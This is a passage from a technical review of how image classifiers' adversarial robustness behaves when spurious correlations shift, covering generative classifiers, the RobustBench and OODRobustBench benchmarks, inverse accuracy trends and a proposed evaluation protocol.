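The experiments do not reproduce the reversal in the two-feature example either, because recognising a new class, such as an unfamiliar kind of flower, differs from recognising a familiar class on a misleading background. The closest test used new sets of images with ImageNet classes. Across four of these sets, ADAPT averaged 7.8% robust accuracy and adversarial prompt tuning averaged 7.7%. On ImageNet-V2, for which Ye and colleagues estimated a substantial correlation shift, ADAPT was slightly worse, at 8.9% against 9.1%.

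### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns which images are likely for each label, whereas most classifiers learn which label is likely for a given image. It then chooses the label under which the image is most probable, adjusting for how common each label is. Li and colleagues argue that this discourages shortcuts, because the model has to represent the whole image. After learning that waterbirds usually appear on water, it can still lower its training loss by learning what the birds look like.

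Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, they add random noise to it, have the model predict the noise once for each possible label, and repeat this with different noise samples. They then pick the label with the smallest average error. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used 100 noise samples, which takes 200 predictions per image because each dataset has two labels. They say diffusion classifiers currently require too much computation to be practical.

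| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| Class-balanced | 31.6% | 68.9% |
| Generative | 79.4% | 69.4% |

Li and colleagues trained all these classifiers from scratch without group labels and did not use worst-group accuracy to select them. But the generative classifier used a pretrained network to compress the images. With a simpler compression method and no pretraining, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 61.7%, still almost twice the figure for standard training. On CelebA, its advantage over class-balanced training was only half a point. It also did better on a domain shift, reaching 90.8% on tissue images from a new hospital, compared with 78.3% for standard training.

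Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, shows when the approach should help. It models each class as a normal distribution and gives more weight to features that vary little within a class. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a shortcut feature, which is always +1 or −1, agrees with the label 90% of the time. With unlimited data, the shortcut gets 5% as much weight as the core feature when the core feature's standard deviation is 0.15, and 80% as much when it is 0.6. In their experiments with the noisier core feature, the generative classifier consistently did worse than an ordinary linear one.

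By the same reasoning, a generative classifier should fail on Colored MNIST, because even a perfect model of the training data would rely more on colour than on shape.

Li and colleagues did not test their models against adversarial attacks. They cite earlier work in which generative classifiers improved adversarial robustness, but those results do not show how robust the Waterbirds and CelebA models are to attacks in their worst groups. Preferring features that vary little within a class does not by itself protect a model against ℓ2 attacks.

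### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Labels needed besides the class | Shift tested | Attacked after the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-wise adversarial training | Domain | Reversed colours; new contexts | No |
| Adversarial group DRO | Group | Rare combinations of label and shortcut | Yes, at ℓ∞ 2/255, with inconsistent Waterbirds figures |
| Model-based domain generalization | Domain | Reversed colours | No |
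| Generated backgrounds with group DRO | Group | Rare combinations of label and background | No |
| ADAPT | None | New classes; new image sets with ImageNet classes | Yes, but without a deliberately reversed correlation |
| Generative classifiers | None | Rare combinations of label and shortcut; a new hospital | No |

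## How to measure robustness when correlations may change

Suppose a classifier withstands attack on 80% of the test images in which the shortcut agrees with the label, but on only 20% of those in which the two conflict. If s is the share of test images in which they agree, the model's overall robust accuracy, in per cent, is

$$A(s)=80s+20(1-s)=20+60s$$

With the 95:5 mix of the Waterbirds training data, this comes to 77%. A balanced test set gives 50%, and a 10:90 mix, as in the reversed coloured digits, gives 26%. The model and the attack are the same in all three cases.

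The 77% figure barely reflects the failure because conflicting images are rare in the training domain. If the model failed on all of them, the figure would drop by only one point, to 76%. With a 95:5 mix, a model can reach a robust accuracy of up to 95% with no robustness in the smaller group.

A developer can predict robust accuracy for any mix of the two groups from their separate figures, as long as the new domain changes only how often each group occurs. If the images within a group also change, for instance because a new camera took them, the developer has to test on new images.

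### A leaderboard for a single distribution

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks robust classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. It fixes the attack budget at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for the two CIFAR sets, and at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two of the attacks follow the model's gradient with automatically adjusted steps, one looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class, and one uses only the model's outputs.

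The rankings exclude models that have zero gradients, use random steps or run an optimisation for each input, because standard attacks tend to overestimate their robustness. This rules out randomised smoothing and would also rule out a diffusion classifier that draws fresh noise for each image.

In 2021 the top CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. That figure was measured on test images from the same distribution as the training data, so it corresponds to the 77% in the example above. RobustBench also ranks models on noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted images, but without an attacker.

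### Attacks on shifted images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended this kind of test to other distributions in *OODRobustBench*. They evaluated 706 models, 187 from RobustBench or other published work and the rest their own. Their 23 dataset shifts comprise 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, and eight alternative test sets, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. For each shift, they attacked the shifted images with the same budgets as RobustBench. AutoAttack would have been too slow for about 60,700 evaluations, so they used an attack that is roughly 32 times faster and gives similar results.

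Six further tests kept the original images and changed the attack. One raised the perturbation budget and one switched to another norm. Two limited the perturbation by a measure of perceived difference, one moved pixels slightly, and one used Laidlaw and Feizi's colour attack. The table shows the average loss of robust accuracy in percentage points.

| Setting | Loss under dataset shifts | Loss under new attacks | Overall loss |
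|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 24 |

A larger loss of robustness can mostly reflect a higher starting point. Li, Wang and colleagues stress that the most robust models lose the most. Their top CIFAR-10 model fell about 30 points, from 70.7% to an average of 40.1%, while the lowest-ranked model in the same table fell 18, from 43.3% to 25.0%. But the two models kept nearly the same share of their robustness, 57% and 58%.

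Some methods did much worse than expected from their rank. HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9, and dropped from 22nd place to 57th overall. CARD-Deck and PLAT, two methods designed for corrupted images, kept clean accuracies of 83.5% and 80.3% under the dataset shifts but had almost no robustness to attack on any images. Measuring robustness in a new domain therefore requires attacking the model there, even if its clean accuracy is high.

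Across models, robust accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted robust accuracy on the shifted sets almost linearly. For most dataset shifts, the fitted line explained more than 90% of the variation between models. Li, Wang and colleagues extended these lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on ordinary images to estimate the highest robust accuracy current methods could reach under dataset shifts. They estimated 66% and 71% in the two CIFAR-10 settings and 43% on ImageNet. For ImageNet images in fog, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on ordinary images corresponds to a gain of only about one point.

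### Which shifts break a correlation

Most of the 23 shifts do not change how shortcuts correlate with labels, so these results provide only limited evidence about shortcuts. Li, Wang and colleagues did not sort their shifts this way, so the last column below is an inference from how each set was made.

| Dataset shift | What changes | Link between shortcut and label |
|---|---|---|
| 15 corruptions | Quality of the same photographs | Preserved |
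| CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC, ImageNet-V2 | New photographs of the same classes | Probably mostly preserved |
| CIFAR10-R, ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | Weakened, mainly because familiar textures and scenes disappear |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a standard network misclassified | Probably broken in many images, but without control |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint together | Broken, along with much else |

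Corruptions such as fog can make a cow and its pasture harder to see, but they preserve the correlation between the two. ImageNet-V2 is less certain, because Ye and colleagues estimated a substantial correlation shift for it but did not identify the feature responsible. Only ObjectNet was designed to break the usual link between objects and backgrounds, and none of the 23 shifts deliberately reverses a correlation. The colour attacks don't test a reversal either, because they allowed colour changes of only 0.06, far too small to turn red into green.

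More recent benchmarks test other kinds of shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests more than 40 classifiers as conditions such as snow or occlusion gradually worsen. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compares nine methods for models that combine several kinds of input, using the same data splits and model-selection rules for all, and also tests them with corrupted and missing inputs. Snow and missing inputs do not reverse a shortcut, but gradual shifts and fixed rules would both be useful in a test that does.

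### Whether the linear relation holds under a reversal

The linear relation is weaker for some of the shifts, including CIFAR10-R, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and contrast. It weakens further when the analysis leaves out the poorer models, so the models that depart from it are mostly the better ones. Since noise and fog preserve the link between object and background, a weak relation is not by itself evidence that a shortcut has stopped working.

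Under a reversal, the relation can change direction. The three classifiers from the linear margin example show this if the old domain supplies the images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label and the reversed domain supplies the rest. Their robust accuracies at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 are:

| Weights (core, spurious) | 95:5 mix | 50:50 mix | 10:90 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 91% | 50% | 13% |
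| (3, 1) | 84% | 64% | 47% |
| (1, 0) | 69% | 69% | 69% |

A developer who picked the most robust model at 95:5 would get the least robust one at 10:90. When models differ in general quality, the better ones tend to do better in both groups, which gives an upward line. When they differ in how much they rely on the shortcut, those that do better in one group do worse in the other. A line fitted to corruptions reflects differences in general quality and can't predict the effect of differences in shortcut reliance.

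Studies of clean accuracy support this. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a shortcut. It shows that when those conditions hold, models with higher accuracy on the original domain no longer tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. Most of the test sets it audits still show that trend, so they could not have tested for reliance on shortcuts.

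Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks to fit every label on coloured digits and on satellite images whose region correlated with the label. Accuracy in the new domain fell as accuracy in the old one rose, but only when many training labels were wrong. Without label noise, the two accuracies rose together despite the spurious correlation. For the coloured digits, this may be because the correlation in the test set was weaker than in training but not reversed, so the shortcut alone did too little harm.

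Robust accuracy in the training domain could be an even worse guide than clean accuracy to how a model will perform when correlations change. When Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images, a stronger colour correlation raised robust accuracy more than clean accuracy while the correlation held. Ranking models by robust accuracy in the training domain can therefore favour reliance on the shortcut more than ranking them by clean accuracy does.

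### Are reversals too rare to matter?

Many researchers read the upward line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. If they were common, the models that do best in the training domain would often do worse than other models elsewhere, but on most benchmarks they do better. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) offers some support for this view from medical images. It reports that models trained in the standard way did worse than chance when an artificial correlation flipped, but that special training methods gave a significant advantage only when the correlation had been extreme.

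Benchmarks may be unlikely to reveal the harm from spurious correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for images on which models with higher accuracy in the training domain were less accurate. Their method, OODSelect, weights each test image and adjusts the weights to make accuracy on the selected images correlate as negatively as possible with accuracy in the training domain.

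For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models with better overall results did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest region. About a quarter of the wildlife photographs from a new camera location formed a subset with a negative correlation, but only 250 of the 3,929 PACS images did.

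A search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so these sizes do not show how often shortcuts fail. But the result isn't just an accident of selection. The researchers chose the images with one set of models and checked the correlation with others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images had a correlation near zero. A negative correlation is still only indirect evidence of a shortcut, because other hidden structure in the data might cause it.

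Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, also found that out-of-distribution performance fell as in-distribution performance rose in several real datasets, without artificially reversed correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of how this can happen. A model trained to detect a collapsed lung learned to rely on the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, do not have the tube.

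The objection is probably right that few new hospitals or cameras will reverse a correlation in 90% of their images, but smaller changes can also do harm. In the opening example, robust accuracy falls by 27 points when the correlation disappears, and it is 20% for patients in the conflicting group, however small that group is. An attacker who can choose the background can also make every image a conflicting one.

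### Weaknesses of the common test sets

Colored MNIST has a clear reversal, but its label noise makes the results harder to interpret because, as Sanyal and colleagues showed, noise can itself change how accuracy in the two domains is related. Results also depend on which domains are available for training. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to the usual three. Accuracy in the worst domain stayed far below the median when the added domain's colours followed the majority pattern, but came much closer to it when they were reversed too. If the only reversed domain is held out for testing, a method trains without any example of the reversal, and adding a second reversed domain can remove most of that difficulty.

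Small test groups also make estimates of robust accuracy imprecise. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so chance alone can move a robust accuracy of 50% for that group by about seven points in either direction. GLEAN's DomainNet test set had only 200 images in total. Reducing the uncertainty to three points in either direction takes about 1,070 images per group.

Editing images to reverse a correlation introduces side effects such as cut edges. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking instead for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that can change a correlation in real data.

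Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task are also close to saturated for clean accuracy. Lynch and colleagues point out that group DRO reaches 90.5% in the worst group, and that balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty. This criticism applies less to robust accuracy, because the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under a weak attack was 64.5% in Chiu and Ma's experiments.

Spawrious, the set of generated dog pictures, is harder. Its classes are balanced from the start, so balancing them cannot help. In the hard one-to-one version, bulldogs appear mostly in the jungle during training and only on mountains at test, where the training images mostly showed dachshunds. The background thus suggests a specific wrong breed. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share two others, and the test set swaps the pairs. All methods reached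 98–99% on images distributed like the training data. After the shift, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored as follows:

| Training method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard | Average of six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.3% | 58.7% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% |
| CORAL | 79.7% | 68.0% | 77.5% |

CORAL penalises differences between training domains in the averages and correlations of the network's features. Networks trained the standard way often misclassified dogs as the breed usually paired with the test background in training, as we would expect if they used the background as a shortcut.

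Spawrious has weaknesses too. Some labels may be wrong, because the automatic captioning model that checked each picture for a dog would not necessarily catch the wrong breed. In the medium one-to-one version, the test corgis stand on snow, which appears in no training image, so part of the shift between training and test is a diversity shift. The published results are clean accuracies, but a tester could also run adversarial attacks on the images.

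### A protocol for testing

A tester should first state which data guided the choice of model and settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* treats a training method without a selection rule as incomplete, and DAT's results on the reversed digits collapsed when no test-domain data guided the choice. Teney and colleagues point out that selecting on the training domain necessarily misses the best models whenever accuracy in the training and test domains is inversely related. A practical compromise is to select on one shifted domain and test on another. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends several test domains and advises against pretraining on labelled images.

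The attack should then start from the shifted images. For each combination of label and shortcut, the tester should report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the number of images. Both accuracies are needed because low robust accuracy can reflect different failures. If a group's robust accuracy is 20% and its clean accuracy is 25%, the model misclassifies most of the images before any attack, whereas if clean accuracy is 80%, the attack makes most of the model's correct answers wrong.

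A fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. For a model with random steps, such an attack might average the gradient over many draws, although even this can be too weak. For ADAPT, it might use the decoy prompts. An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack tried.

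Varying the strength of the correlation is informative only if the tester retrains the model each time. For a fixed model and fixed groups of images, the score on any test mix is just a weighted average of the scores on the two groups. Retraining with a shortcut that matches the label in, for example, 60%, 80%, 95% and 99% of training images shows at what point the model starts to fail on images where the shortcut and label conflict. The tester can also vary the shortcut itself, from a pale tint to a vivid one.

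Testing at a single noise level can miss large differences between models. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on clean and slightly noisy digits and tested them at ten noise levels. At the fourth level, a ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.4% accuracy and one trained with spectral decoupling reached 97.8%. At the sixth level, they reached 54.8% and 76.5%. These accuracies were measured without adversarial attacks, but a test at one correlation strength could miss a similar difference.

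For certified models, the tester should also count the inputs that are certified but wrong. If CR_i is the certified radius for image i, the share at radius r is

$$W(r)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)\ne y_i\ \text{and}\ CR_i\ge r\big]$$

In the linear example after the reversal, the model with weights (1, 2) has a certified accuracy of 3% at a radius of 0.5 and gives certified wrong answers on 80% of inputs. That share is 21% for the weights (3, 1) and 7% for the core-only model. Certified accuracy alone would not distinguish the first model from one whose predictions are uncertified on nearly every input. The difference matters because an operator could refer uncertified cases to a person. Measuring the share of certified wrong answers requires correct labels, so the label noise in Colored MNIST would distort it.
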